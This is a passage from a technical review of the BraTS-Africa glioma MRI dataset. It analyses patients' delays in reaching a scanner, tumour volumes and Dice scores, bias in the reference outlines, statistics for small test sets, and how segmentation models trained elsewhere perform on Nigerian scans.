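| Zimbabwe | 49 gliomas of all grades | under 1 month in most | not given | 70 or more in 61% |

The Enugu delay comes from *State of high-grade glioma care in Africa* (2026), Okamon, Dossou and colleagues' review of 25 studies. The review also reports delays of 2.4 months for a series from Cameroon and 3.5 months for four patients in Côte d'Ivoire. It puts the share of Enugu patients in good condition at 37%, which is higher than Ndubuisi and colleagues' figure. The review covers only 11 of Africa's 54 countries and does not include Ghana.

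Patients elsewhere seem to reach a scanner sooner. *Glioblastoma in the real-world setting* reports a median of 4 to 13 days from first symptom to first MRI in Austria, depending on the symptom. *Symptoms in primary care with time to diagnosis of brain tumours* reports a median of 24 days for the whole route to diagnosis among 226 British patients. In *Histological and molecular glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype*, 191 patients had a median of five weeks from the start of illness to admission and a median Karnofsky score of 80. The Ethiopian median of three months is the best African figure to compare with these. The Kenyan mean of 106 days has a standard deviation of 162 days, so a few very long delays must account for much of that mean.

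All of these intervals depend on what counts as the first symptom. *'It was nothing that you would think was anything'* reports detailed interviews with 39 British glioma patients, 26% of whom had waited more than a year before consulting anyone. A doctor's notes would probably have recorded a much shorter delay for some of them. Patients who arrive after a short delay can still have large tumours or be very ill. The Kaduna patients arrived after five weeks with a mean Karnofsky score of 40.

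Money was the most common reason for delay in Jokonya and colleagues' study, followed by doctors' initial misdiagnoses and patients' hopes that their symptoms would pass. Danjuma and colleagues suspect that doctors treat many headaches as malaria or typhoid first, partly because a scan is expensive and hard to get. In Ghana, an MRI costs about 3,000 cedis at some public facilities, according to the Ghanaian Times' *Brain tumour patients priced out of MRI scans* (2026). The article is about tumours near the pineal gland, but a patient with a suspected glioma needs the same scan.

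Delays continue after the scan. Ethiopian patients waited an average of 16 weeks between diagnosis and treatment, whereas those in Eldoret had surgery after 12 days. BraTS-Africa uses scans from before surgery, so a tumour's size in the data depends partly on whether it was scanned at the first visit or in the week of the operation.

### Patients who never reach a scanner

Jokonya and colleagues saw many people with symptoms of a brain tumour who could not afford imaging. Only one of their 49 patients was unemployed, and 86% lived in cities, although 67% of Zimbabweans live in rural areas. White Zimbabweans made up 14% of the patients but 0.3% of the population, so relative to population they appeared more than 50 times as often as Black Zimbabweans. Ogbole and colleagues put the usual white-to-Black ratio for glioblastoma at about two to one. Seven white patients are too few for a precise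 estimate, but biology is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the difference.

Patients missing from the series probably outnumber those in it. Ogbole and colleagues put the annual incidence of malignant glioma at 4 to 5 per 100,000 people, which would mean 540 to 680 cases a year among Zimbabwe's 13.6 million people. Jokonya and colleagues counted 52 gliomas of all grades there in two years, an average of 26 a year. Zimbabwe has a young population, and gliomas are less common in Black people, but even a quarter of the usual rate would give at least 135 cases a year.

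The effect of late presentation on the tumours in a dataset is hard to predict. If people pay for a scan only once they are very ill, small tumours will be missing. But the fastest-growing tumours may kill patients before they reach a hospital, and people who can afford a scan may also be those who come early. Nearly all hospital series include only patients with a tissue diagnosis, which normally requires surgery, and Ogbole and colleagues report that a large proportion of patients refuse surgery. BraTS-Africa accepted diagnoses from imaging, so it can include these patients. But it requires four sequences with a contrast injection, so it leaves out anyone who could pay only for a plain scan.

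### What advanced tumours look like on MRI

A large glioblastoma typically has an enhancing rim, a centre of dead tissue and a wide area of oedema around it, as Senhaji, Louati and colleagues describe in *EGFR Amplification and IDH Mutations in Glioblastoma Patients of the Northeast of Morocco* (2017). All 14 tumours in Ibadan had oedema and caused midline shift, pushing the middle of the brain 3.6 to 17.5 mm towards the opposite side. Three of the tumours had grown into both hemispheres. The rigid alignment that BraTS uses cannot undo a midline shift, so the ventricles and deep structures stay out of place in the processed scan. BraTS-GLI also contains tumours with midline shift, so a model trained on it will have learned from some. The question is whether African scans show larger shifts more often.

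Only one of the Ibadan tumours showed bleeding, perhaps partly because of the scanner. Old blood disturbs the magnetic field in proportion to the field's strength, so small bleeds are harder to see at 0.2 T than at 1.5 T. Bleeding matters for segmentation because models confuse it with enhancing tumour. Adewole and colleagues list this as a common error in automatic segmentation, along with outlines of enhancing tumour that extend into blood vessels and areas of oedema drawn too large or too small.

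Very large tumours can also exceed the block of the scan that a network processes at once. The largest tumour in Ibadan, at 262 mL, would be 79 mm across if it were a sphere. With 20 mm of oedema on every side it would measure 119 mm, and the shortest side of the block in Kirscher and colleagues' nnU-Net is 112 mm, so no single block could contain the whole lesion. The software reduces the problem by averaging its predictions over overlapping blocks, but the network still has to label one edge of the oedema without the opposite edge in the same block.

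### Gliomatosis cerebri

Adewole and colleagues also suspect that gliomatosis cerebri is more common in sub-Saharan Africa. The World Health Organization's 2007 classification treated this as a separate type of tumour, a glioma that infiltrates at least three lobes of the brain, often on both sides. The 2016 edition dropped the diagnosis, and pathologists now regard gliomatosis cerebri as a growth pattern that several kinds of diffuse glioma can show, including glioblastoma, as Radiopaedia's *Glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype* notes.

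There is very little evidence that gliomatosis cerebri is more common in Africa. Adewole and colleagues call the higher rate "suspected" but do not count cases in their description of the data, and the Ibadan and Ethiopian series do not count them either. The nearest figures are three Ibadan tumours that crossed both hemispheres and five of 40 Ethiopian patients who had several separate tumours, but neither finding is the same as gliomatosis cerebri. A reliable comparison would need to apply one definition to unselected patients in both regions.

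Even an accurately counted difference could have several explanations. A glioma that has grown for many months has had more time to infiltrate, so a high rate might reflect delay rather than a different disease. Some cases may also have been misdiagnosed, because BraTS-Africa relied on imaging for diagnosis. Infections and lymphoma can also produce widespread bright areas on FLAIR, and HIV makes some of these conditions more common. Jokonya and colleagues warn that lymphoma can resemble glioblastoma even under the microscope.

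Diffuse growth would make segmentation harder whatever its cause. The edge of the whole tumour fades into normal brain, so two careful radiologists can draw it several millimetres apart. Much of the tumour may not enhance, which makes the border between core and oedema a matter of judgement. Where nothing enhances, BraTS penalises a model for marking any enhancing tumour.

### How size changes the Dice score

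Larger tumours tend to get higher Dice scores for the same error. Suppose the true tumour is a sphere of radius r and the prediction is a sphere with the same centre that is too small by δ all round. The prediction then lies entirely inside the tumour and fills a fraction q of it:

q = (1 − δ/r)³

Dice = 2q / (1 + q)

| True volume | Radius | Dice, 1 mm too small | Dice, 3 mm too small |
|---|---|---|---|
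| 1 mL | 6.2 mm | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 10 mL | 13.4 mm | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 100 mL | 28.8 mm | 0.95 | 0.84 |

A 1 mm error lowers Dice by 0.26 for the 1 mL tumour and by 0.05 for the 100 mL tumour. HD95 is 1 mm for all three sizes, so it is worth reporting alongside Dice when two groups of patients may have tumours of different sizes.

The effect is much weaker among tumours that are already large. Going from 36 mL, the mean in Vogl and colleagues' study, to the 110 mL of Eldoret raises Dice from 0.925 to 0.949 at a 1 mm boundary error. In a small test set, random variation could easily hide an increase of 0.02. The increase also disappears if the boundary error grows from 1 mm to 1.45 mm, because Dice in this model depends only on the ratio of δ to r. Blurred edges could easily add that 0.45 mm.

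Shape matters as well as volume. For a small error δ on any shape with surface area S and volume V,

Dice ≈ 1 − δS / (2V)

so a thin structure loses more than a compact one. Take a 100 mL tumour whose enhancing part is a rim 4 mm thick around a dead centre. The rim has a volume of 36 mL. If the model draws it 1 mm too thin on both the inside and the outside, half of the rim is missing and Dice is 0.67. That is lower than the 0.74 for a solid 1 mL lesion with the same error. A late tumour with a large dead centre can therefore score well for the whole tumour and badly for enhancing tumour.

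Distortion of the surrounding brain, bleeding and infiltration all reduce the advantage that large tumours give a segmentation model. Late presentation could therefore raise or lower a model's average score, and the direction may differ between the three tumour regions.

### Where a current model fails

Kirscher and colleagues examined which tumours their nnU-Net segmented badly. They used 1,351 labelled cases of adult glioma, meningioma and brain metastases, none of them from the African data. They trained five networks, each on a different four fifths of the cases, so that each case could be scored with a network that had not trained on it. Dice was defined for all three regions in 1,343 cases. They classed the lowest tenth as failures, which gave 135 cases with a mean Dice below about 0.79.

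The median volume of enhancing tumour was 1.04 mL in the failures and 18.66 mL in the other cases. The effect size implies that a randomly chosen failure has a smaller enhancing tumour than a randomly chosen non-failure about 90% of the time. The difference persisted when failure was defined as the lowest 5% or the lowest 20%. Much of it follows from geometry, since a 1 mm error in the sphere model gives a Dice of 0.75 at 1.04 mL and 0.91 at 18.66 mL.

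After adjustment for the volumes of the enhancing and whole tumour, Dice was also lower when the enhancing tumour was in more pieces (a partial correlation of −0.26) and higher when one piece held most of it (0.35). The proportion of the whole tumour that enhanced made no clear difference. The example images show a small lesion that the network missed, a fragmented one that it outlined only in part, and one whose border it drew too far inwards. The outline of the whole tumour was accurate in all three.

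Kirscher and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and caution that it may not apply to the African or paediatric cases. Some of the pattern may reflect a difference between metastases and gliomas, because small, scattered enhancing lesions are typical of brain metastases and the training set did not identify which cases had which disease. If African tumours are larger, they should produce fewer failures of the first kind. Whether they produce more of the second depends on how often the enhancing rim of a late-presenting tumour breaks into separate pieces, particularly on thick slices.

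Similar caution applies to the 0.075 drop in mean Dice (95% interval 0.052 to 0.098) between their 271 held-out cases and 450 official validation cases. Dice fell by 0.092 for the tumour core, 0.086 for enhancing tumour and 0.046 for the whole tumour. Shet and colleagues, also using nnU-Net, found nearly the same gaps on the official validation set, so the drop is reproducible, but its cause is still unclear.

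African cases are unlikely to account for the whole drop. The organisers do not disclose how many the validation set contains, but the BraTS-Africa task has used 35 validation cases. If there were 35 here and the network scored 0 on every one, the average would fall by only about 0.070. The paediatric tumours and other differences between the two sets must also contribute, but the share due to each cannot be worked out from the pooled scores.

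### Volumes in BraTS-Africa and BraTS-GLI

Adewole and colleagues' description of BraTS-Africa contains no tumour volumes, no comparison with BraTS-GLI and no figures for how long the patients had symptoms. The challenge therefore started from an untested assumption that its tumours are more advanced.

The hospital series make the assumption plausible, but their patients differ from those in BraTS-Africa. Doctors in Ibadan and Eldoret used scanners of 0.2 to 0.5 T, while the BraTS-Africa scans come from 1.5 T machines. High-field scanners in Nigeria are increasingly private, according to *Management of glioblastoma*, and patients who can pay to use one may be more like the mostly urban, employed Zimbabweans who saw a neurosurgeon within a month.

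Measuring the difference would take little work. Both datasets have public training labels on the same 1 mm grid, and the alignment to the template does not stretch the brain, so counting the voxels with a given label gives its volume in cubic millimetres. A researcher could compare the distributions of whole tumour, core and enhancing tumour volumes, and count the separate pieces of enhancement as Kirscher and colleagues did. Because thick slices would bias the result, a difference of about 16% between the two datasets would not be evidence of late presentation. A twofold difference like the one in the hospital series would be hard to explain any other way.

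## The BraTS-Africa dataset and what it can measure

The tumours in BraTS-Africa are larger than those in older BraTS data. Kaşkaya and Şen (2026), in *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, measured a median whole-tumour volume of 163 mL in 95 African gliomas and 100 mL in 24 gliomas from BraTS 2020. What that difference means depends on which patients the dataset includes, how hospitals scanned them and how annotators outlined the tumours.

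### Who built it

Udunna Anazodo of McGill University and Maruf Adewole of the Medical Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in Lagos organise the project with the Consortium for Advancement of MRI Education and Research in Africa (CAMERA). CAMERA also ran the 2020 scanner survey. The Lacuna Fund, which finances machine learning datasets, paid for the collection.

Nigerian centres made the BraTS-Africa scans between 2010 and 2022, before surgery and as part of routine care. Asking patients for consent years later was not feasible, so five ethics boards, one at Western University in Canada and four in Nigeria, approved using the scans without it. The dataset was the first public, annotated set of brain images from an African population when Adewole and colleagues described it in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Anyone can download it from The Cancer Imaging Archive.

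### Why papers disagree about its size

Papers give several different sizes for BraTS-Africa, and most of them are correct for some part of it.

| Number of patients | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 60 | Challenge training cases, released with outlines |
| 35 | Challenge validation cases, scored on the organisers' server |
| 75 | Probably the 60 training cases and an earlier validation set of 15 |
| 95 | Training plus validation cases; also the number of gliomas in The Cancer Imaging Archive |
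| 115 | Patients with glioma in the 2023 and 2024 challenges |
| 146 | Everyone in The Cancer Imaging Archive: 95 with glioma and 51 with other tumours |

*Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning for improved Convolutional Baseline for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2024) gives the figure of 75, and the explanation in the table is a guess based on the arithmetic. *Brain tumor segmentation in Sub-Saharan Africa patient population* (Adewole, Rudie and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' account of the two challenges, gives the figure of 115. If the 115 include the 60 training and 35 validation cases, 20 remain for the hidden test set.

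Kaşkaya and Şen point out that the organisers do not explain how the 95 challenge cases relate to the 95 gliomas in the archive. They are probably the same patients, because the BraTS design document for the 2025 challenge describes preparations to submit the training and validation data to that archive. Both releases label cases "BraTS-SSA" followed by a five-digit number, so matching the numbers should settle the question. The archive includes outlines for all 95 cases. If the patients are the same, the outlines for the 35 validation cases are now public, and a model trained on the whole archive release has been trained on the cases that the challenge server uses to score it.

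Two studies report scores "on BraTS-Africa" for different groups of patients, because only one includes the 51 other tumours. Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?*, tested on all 146 patients, while Kaşkaya and Şen left out the 51 to avoid confusing a change of hospital with a change of disease.

Sources also disagree about which countries the data came from. Bonato and colleagues wrote that the 2024 data included institutions in Tanzania and Ghana. The abstract of the organisers' 2026 paper names no countries, but *BraTS-Africa Advances Inclusive Medical AI*, a summary of the paper, places all 115 patients at seven imaging centres in Nigeria and describes expansion to other African countries as a future possibility. The summary comes from DQBM, the University of Zurich department whose Menze Lab helped to organise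 the challenge. The volunteers who corrected the outlines also all worked at Nigerian hospitals. The claim about Tanzania and Ghana is therefore almost certainly wrong, and may have started as a plan to include those countries. The number of centres is less clear, since the dataset paper reports six for its 146 patients. The challenge may include a centre that is missing from the archive.

### Are these low-field scans?

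According to Kaşkaya and Şen's summary of the dataset paper, all the BraTS-Africa scans come from 1.5 T machines of five models (Siemens Magnetom Essenza, Toshiba Vantage Elan, Philips Achieva, GE SIGNA Explorer and GE SIGNA Creator). Slices are 3 to 5 mm thick, depending on the centre. Two later descriptions of the data don't fit these details. *EMedNeXt* (2025), a challenge entry, describes the data as capturing the noise of "low-field MRI scanners", while *Deep Ensemble approach for Enhancing Brain Tumor Segmentation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2025) describes high-quality scans from "advanced MRI machines".

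The BraTS-Africa scans are thick-slice but not low-field. BraTS 2020 also contains 1.5 T scans, alongside 3 T ones. Thick slices are not unique to the African data either. Kaşkaya and Şen also tested on scans of 39 glioblastoma patients from a hospital in Spain, taken at 1.5 T with FLAIR slices of up to 4 mm.

Mielcarz and colleagues cite the dataset paper's finding that the African scans have a lower signal-to-noise ratio and more voxels affected by artefacts than scans from a Western BraTS group. Thick slices should raise the signal-to-noise ratio, so the cause is more likely to be short scans, basic receiver coils, poor maintenance or patients moving. The organisers had already removed poor-quality scans, so everyday scans at the same centres are probably worse than the released ones.

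BraTS-Africa contains no scans from permanent magnets below 0.3 T, which made up most of Nigeria's MRI scanners in the 2015–2016 survey by Ogbole and colleagues. A model that does well on the dataset can handle thick-slice 1.5 T scans from better-equipped Nigerian centres, but its performance on these low-field scanners remains unknown.

### Larger tumours, fainter on FLAIR

Kaşkaya and Şen measured the released images directly. Their contrast index is the median brightness inside the whole-tumour outline minus the median in normal-looking brain, divided by the interquartile range of the normal-looking brain. A higher value means the tumour stands out more.

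| Median per patient | BraTS 2020 (24) | Spanish hospital (39) | BraTS-Africa (95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour volume | 100 mL | 111 mL | 163 mL |
| Enhancing tumour volume | 15 mL | 18 mL | 31 mL |
| Separate pieces of whole tumour | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| FLAIR contrast index | 2.00 | 2.15 | 1.32 |

The Spanish patients are the better comparison for tumour size, because seven of the 24 BraTS 2020 patients had low-grade gliomas, which often enhance little. The African whole tumours are still 47% larger than the Spanish ones, and the enhancing parts 73% larger. Thick slices might add 16%, going by Vogl and colleagues' measurements. Kaşkaya and Şen caution that annotators may also have drawn the African outlines more widely. But for spherical tumours, they would have had to draw the border about 4 mm further out all round to produce the whole difference. That is a lot for people following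 the same protocol, so at least part of the difference is probably real, which fits late presentation.

The low FLAIR index is harder to interpret because it could come from weaker contrast in the scans or from outlines that include some normal brain.

Some scans do not cover the whole head. In 21 of the 95 patients the brain mask reaches the edge of the image, and one patient has a measured brain volume of only 878 mL, which suggests that the scan cut off part of the brain.

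### How annotators made the reference outlines

Software drew the first outline of each tumour, a step that Adewole and colleagues (2023) describe in two ways. In one passage, three earlier BraTS networks (nnU-Net, DeepScan and DeepMedic) each outline the tumour, and the STAPLE algorithm combines the results, giving more weight to the networks it estimates to be more reliable. In another, the first outline comes from an nnU-Net trained on BraTS 2021 data. Either way, the networks were trained mostly on scans from high-income countries.

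Volunteers with radiology training then corrected the automatic outline by hand in ITK-SNAP, a program for editing outlines on 3D scans, using the four sequences and the subtraction image. The 2025 design document lists nine volunteers at eight Nigerian hospitals. Two senior radiologists reviewed each result and either approved it or sent it back, as many times as necessary. Board-certified neuroradiologists with at least five years' experience gave the final approval. The approvers listed for 2025 are Jeffrey Rudie in San Diego and Oluyemisi Toyobo and Olubukola Omidiji in Lagos.

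### How the starting outline can hide part of the gap

An annotator who starts from a plausible outline drawn by software tends to fix obvious mistakes and leave small ones, so the reference segmentation keeps some of the software's errors. A new model trained on the same data as the software probably makes similar errors, so it loses fewer points for them.

Suppose a spherical tumour has a volume of 100 mL and a radius of 28.8 mm. The software draws the radius 1 mm too small on a good source scan and 2 mm too small on an African scan, and annotators correct half of the error in both cases. A new model then makes the same errors as the software.

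| Scan | Model's error | Dice against an outline drawn from scratch | Dice against the corrected outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 mm | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| African | 2 mm | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Gap | | 0.055 | 0.028 |

Scoring against the corrected outlines hides about half of the gap and makes it impossible to recognise a better model. On the African scan, a model that drew the true border exactly would score 0.947, almost the same as the model that was 2 mm off.

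The gap shrinks only if the software did worse on African scans and annotators left a similar share of its errors uncorrected. If the organisers' review caught nearly all the errors, very little of the gap is hidden. Large mistakes are the least likely to survive, since a reviewer would notice a missing tumour, but both the software and the reviewer could miss a small satellite lesion.

No published comparison directly tests whether drawing the starting outlines with nnU-Net biased the references toward source-trained models, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Kaşkaya and Şen ran a system trained on BraTS 2020 that detects the tumour and then outlines it. On BraTS-Africa it found no tumour in three patients and scored below 0.5 in nine. The references therefore include tumours that a source-trained model can miss. This is weak evidence against such a bias, because nnU-Net works differently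 and may have found those tumours itself.

Two other observations, however, suggest that the reference outlines may be biased towards models. The BraTS 2020 outlines, which people drew or revised by hand, have a median of 3.5 separate pieces, while the African and Spanish outlines, which both started from a network's output, have a median of one. Software may leave simpler outlines behind, although the patients differ too. Human experts also agree with each other at a Dice of only about 0.85 for the whole tumour, according to earlier BraTS work that Kaşkaya and Şen cite. One network in *Brain Tumor Segmentation in the Sub-Saharan African Population Using Segmentation-Aware Data Augmentation* (Ankomah, Ayivor and colleagues, 2025) had a lesion-wise score of 0.912 on the African validation cases. A reference biased towards models could explain why a model agrees with it better than experts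 agree with each other, but large tumours also raise Dice, and a trained model can learn the habits of one group of annotators.

For 2025, BraTS planned to have several experts independently re-outline some of the African test cases, to compare algorithms with the disagreement between experts. This would also measure how much the automatic outlines influence annotators, if the experts started from a blank scan. An easier check would be to publish the original automatic outlines beside the final ones, so that anyone could calculate how much the annotators changed.

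### What 35 cases can resolve

If Dice varies between patients with standard deviation s, the 95% interval around the mean of n patients extends about

t × s / √n

on either side, where t is close to 2. For 35 cases and a standard deviation of 0.2, that is 2.03 × 0.2 / 5.92 = 0.069. A standard deviation of 0.2 is easy to reach. If 33 patients score 0.90 and a model misses the tumour completely in the other two, it is already 0.21.

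| Patients | Half-width if s = 0.1 | Half-width if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (possible size of the hidden test set) | 0.047 | 0.094 |
| 35 (African validation set) | 0.034 | 0.069 |
| 95 (all released gliomas) | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 219 (BraTS 2021 validation set) | 0.013 | 0.027 |

A model with a mean Dice of 0.83 on the 35 validation cases could have a true mean anywhere from 0.76 to 0.90. Comparing it with a large source test set doesn't help much, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small African sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size δ, a study needs roughly (2.8 × s / δ)² African patients, where s is the standard deviation of Dice across patients. If s is 0.2, that is about 31 patients for a gap of 0.10 and 125 for a gap of 0.05. A comparison on the validation set can therefore detect a severe drop but will usually miss a moderate one.

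Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, because a difficult patient is difficult for both. If the difference between the models has a standard deviation of 0.05 across patients, the confidence interval shrinks to about ±0.017. This advantage disappears when one model misses a tumour that the other finds.

Such failures strongly affect the mean Dice. In Kaşkaya and Şen's data, the nine patients with a Dice below 0.5 accounted for 60% of the loss traced to the detector. A random sample of 35 of the 95 patients would usually include between one and six of those nine, and the difference between one and six would change the system's mean Dice by at least 0.04, even with the same model. Results also vary between training runs. Three tumour-core detectors that differed only in their random starting point had mean Dice scores up to 0.058 apart on BraTS-Africa, compared with 0.018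 on the BraTS 2020 cases.

### Repeated scoring on the same patients

In 2025 BraTS let teams submit to the validation server many times but allowed only two submissions in the final test phase. The limit matters because the best score from many attempts reflects luck as well as quality.

Ankomah and colleagues scored 19 versions of their models on the 35 validation cases, and the average lesion-wise Dice ranged from 0.810 to 0.867. If all 19 were equally good, and the difference between any two versions' scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 across patients, chance would put the highest average about 0.02 above its true value. Many of the versions share components, which would make this inflation smaller.

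The score of 0.867 came from a combination of two networks, the better of which scored 0.865 alone. The team first left out the network that had looked weakest, then found that including it helped. Dropping another network also helped slightly. These decisions are reasonable for a competition entry, but each one used the validation scores, so the final score is no longer an unbiased estimate of performance on new patients. Other teams have tuned on the same 35 cases, so the field can drift towards methods that happen to suit those cases. Only the hidden test set avoids this problem, and it may have fewer than 35 cases.

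### What the files leave out

The organisers did not release patients' ages or sexes. Five scanner models produced the data, but the file conversion removed the record of which one scanned each patient. Researchers therefore cannot check whether a segmentation model fails more often on one manufacturer's images, or train on five centres and test on a sixth.

Missing centre labels also make the intervals above too narrow. Patients from one hospital share a scanner and a protocol, so their scores tend to be alike. If m patients come from each centre and the correlation between their scores is ρ, then n patients carry only as much information as

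n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 35 patients spread evenly over seven centres and a modest correlation of 0.1, that is 25 patients, and the half-width of the interval rises from 0.069 to 0.083.

BraTS-Africa does not include patients' ages, so nobody can say whether they were younger than those in BraTS 2020 or whether an age difference affects the scores. Age matters because younger adults more often have slower-growing gliomas that enhance less. Mouheb and colleagues also tested models on a Nigerian dementia dataset that does include ages. They found that the patients and healthy volunteers differed substantially in age, and warned that their models might be recognising age instead of dementia.

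Pathologists did not confirm the diagnoses, and all the data comes from Nigeria. Scanners, referral habits and other illnesses differ between Nigeria and other parts of the region. HIV, for example, is much more common in southern Africa. Results from Nigerian centres are therefore only a first guess for the rest of the region.

### The Africa Neuroimaging Archive and wider collection

BraTS-Africa is meant to start a larger collection. *Africa Neuroimaging Archive (AfNiA)* (Anazodo, Adewole and Dako, 2026) describes a public repository of annotated brain MRI from a network of local clinics. The repository has a transfer procedure for clinics without a digital image archive or an internet connection, so it could include hospitals that ordinary data sharing leaves out. Its organisers are writing rules for access and ethical use because the region lacks its own data protection rules for this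 purpose.

Wogu and colleagues found only one MRI scanner in Africa dedicated to research, at the University of Cape Town, so almost all images have to come from busy hospital scanners. Ethical and legal rules make these clinical scans harder to share, and researchers questioned for the study complained that there were no national or continental repositories to put them in.

The glioma data is the archive's first release. Anazodo and colleagues plan others for pituitary adenoma, ischaemic stroke and epilepsy, but give no case numbers or dates. Those releases would add no gliomas to the test data, though clinics that join for stroke or epilepsy could later contribute glioma scans too, including some from weaker magnets and from outside Nigeria.

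## How models trained elsewhere perform on African scans

Several teams have trained a model on BraTS scans from high-income countries and tested it on BraTS-Africa without further training. The change in mean Dice ranges from a loss of about 0.2 to a gain of 0.05. Much of this variation comes from large differences in network quality and from small test sets.

### Networks that lost a lot

In *Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning for improved Convolutional Baseline for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, Adhikari, Kulung and colleagues trained MedNeXt-S, a small convolutional network, on the 1,251 labelled cases of BraTS 2021. Its Dice score, averaged over the three tumour regions, was 0.70 on BraTS 2021 evaluation cases and 0.50 on the African validation cases. The drop of 0.20 is well outside the margin of about 0.07 for 35 patients, so this network did perform worse on the African scans.

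But Adhikari and colleagues' score of 0.70 is low for BraTS 2021. *Multimodal CNN Networks for Brain Tumor Segmentation in MRI* (Zeineldin, Karar and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.88 for nnU-Net on that edition's validation cases. Adhikari and colleagues shrank every scan to 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, which makes a voxel almost 1.9 mm wide within the slice, so an enhancing rim 2 mm thick is about one voxel across. They augmented the training scans only by flipping, rotating, scaling and shifting them and by adding noise. The network therefore never trained on artificially blurred or low-contrast images, although the African scans have thick slices and a faint FLAIR signal. A stronger network may not show the same drop.

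*Addressing Domain Shift in Low-Resource Neuroimaging* states in its abstract that models "degrade sharply" on sub-Saharan scans. A transformer-based network with 12 million parameters, trained on the 1,251 adult cases of BraTS 2023, scored a mean Dice of 0.681 on BraTS-Africa. The only score on source data, 0.891, was measured after the network had been fine-tuned on African scans. The abstract describes source performance as "preserved", so the network probably scored about the same before fine-tuning, which would make the drop about 0.21. This supports the claim for one compact network but not for models in general.

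Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, compared ways of adjusting a model to unlabelled scans. Their baseline, an unadapted U-Net, scored 0.705 on held-out source cases and 0.595 on the 60 African training cases. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SmaRT*, report an African baseline of 0.523 for enhancing tumour, 0.515 for the core and 0.747 for the whole tumour. These average 0.5951, which matches Yu and colleagues' figure to four decimal places. The average HD95 is also the same in both papers, at 23.04 mm, and the papers share nine researchers, so the two baselines should count as one measurement.

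Both papers used the adult glioma set of BraTS 2024 as source data. Those scans show patients after treatment, while the African patients had not yet had surgery. BraTS 2024 gives the surgical cavity its own label, but the U-Net had only four outputs including background, so cavities probably counted as background. A network trained that way could also leave out the dead tissue at the centre of an untreated glioblastoma, which would help explain why the core scored lowest. The drop of 0.11 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change from treated to untreated tumours. The U-Net also used scans shrunk to 128 × 128 × 128 voxels and, like MedNeXt-S, performed poorly on its own source data.

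### Networks that lost little or nothing

Amod, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, rebuilt a U-Net pipeline that came second in BraTS 2022. They trained one version on only the 1,251 BraTS-GLI cases, for 100 epochs, and submitted it to the challenge servers for both populations. The servers scored each lesion separately.

| Region | Dice on 219 BraTS-GLI cases | Dice on 15 African cases |
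|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.798 | 0.747 |
| Tumour core | 0.821 | 0.822 |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.785 | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.801 | 0.800 |

The mean did not change, but the whole-tumour score fell by 0.05 and the enhancing-tumour score rose by 0.05. With 15 patients, neither difference is distinguishable from chance, since the whole-tumour score has a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.14. One patient lowered the mean by 0.03. Every version of the network scored about 0.36 on that patient's scan, including those trained on African data.

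The whole tumour is still the most worrying region. The network scored below 0.5 on it in 40% of the patients, which Amod and colleagues attribute to oedema that the network could not separate from normal brain. That fits Kaşkaya and Şen's finding that African tumours stand out less on FLAIR. However, the lesion-wise HD95 for the whole tumour works out at about 77 mm, and a blurred border cannot produce errors that large. The network would reach that figure if it missed or falsely detected about one lesion in five, because each of those counts as 374 mm, so many of the errors were probably of this kind.

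After fine-tuning on 60 African cases, the same network scored 0.908 for the whole tumour on the same 15 patients. The scans therefore contained enough information to reproduce the reference outline, but the network was not using it before fine-tuning. The scores cannot show whether it lacked experience with the images or with the annotators' way of outlining oedema.

Zeineldin and colleagues found that a model trained elsewhere did better on African scans. They combined three networks trained for BraTS (nnU-Net, DeepSCAN and their own DeepSeg) and won the 2022 challenge on both its main test set and a separate sub-Saharan one.

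| Region | BraTS test set, mean (median) Dice | African test set, mean (median) Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0.929 (0.960) | 0.974 (0.987) |
| Tumour core | 0.879 (0.964) | 0.959 (0.984) |
| Enhancing tumour | 0.880 (0.935) | 0.902 (0.949) |

Part of the gain may be luck, because a small test set may happen to contain no complete failures. Zeineldin and colleagues do not give the number of African cases, and Amod and colleagues describe the set as small. On the main test set, a few complete failures pulled the mean for the core below the 25th percentile. If segmentation fails in one patient in 20, a test set of 20 patients contains no failures about 36% of the time. But the medians rose too, and a few failures barely affect a median. Larger tumours would explain only a little of the rise in the medians. In the sphere model, increasing the volume from 100 to 163 mL with the same boundary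 error raises a whole-tumour Dice of 0.960 by less than 0.01.

The reference outlines are a more likely explanation for the Dice of 0.987. For a spherical tumour of 163 mL, that score means the predicted boundary is off by about 0.3 mm, on scans whose slices are 3 to 5 mm thick. *Addressing Domain Shift in Low-Resource Neuroimaging* puts the agreement between human raters on BraTS-Africa much lower, at 0.78 to 0.82. Adewole and colleagues report that the software that drew the first outlines for the 2023 data included two of Zeineldin and colleagues' three networks and the STAPLE algorithm that merged their results. If the organisers prepared the 2022 test outlines in the same way, the score mostly reflects how little the annotators changed the software's outlines. The experiment is decent evidence that good source-trained networks can find these tumours, but very weak evidence of how accurately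 they outline them.

### The same African patients, a different training set

Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, trained a standard 3D U-Net on 1,251 adult gliomas scanned before surgery. Without adaptation, it had a mean Dice of 0.784 and an HD95 of 21.3 mm on the 60 African training cases. They do not report a score on source data, so their experiment cannot show whether performance dropped on the African scans. It is useful for comparison with Wang and colleagues, whose U-Net scored 0.595 on what are almost certainly the same 60 patients.

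That comparison uses the same scanners, tumours and reference outlines, so the difference of 0.19 must come from the models' source data, image processing and training. This difference is about as large as the biggest drops attributed to African scans. Deng and colleagues trained on scans taken before surgery and kept more resolution, with volumes of 160 × 192 × 160 voxels. It is unclear how much each choice contributed.

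Both papers also wrongly describe the African scans as low-field, which would credit a weak magnet with errors that it cannot have caused.

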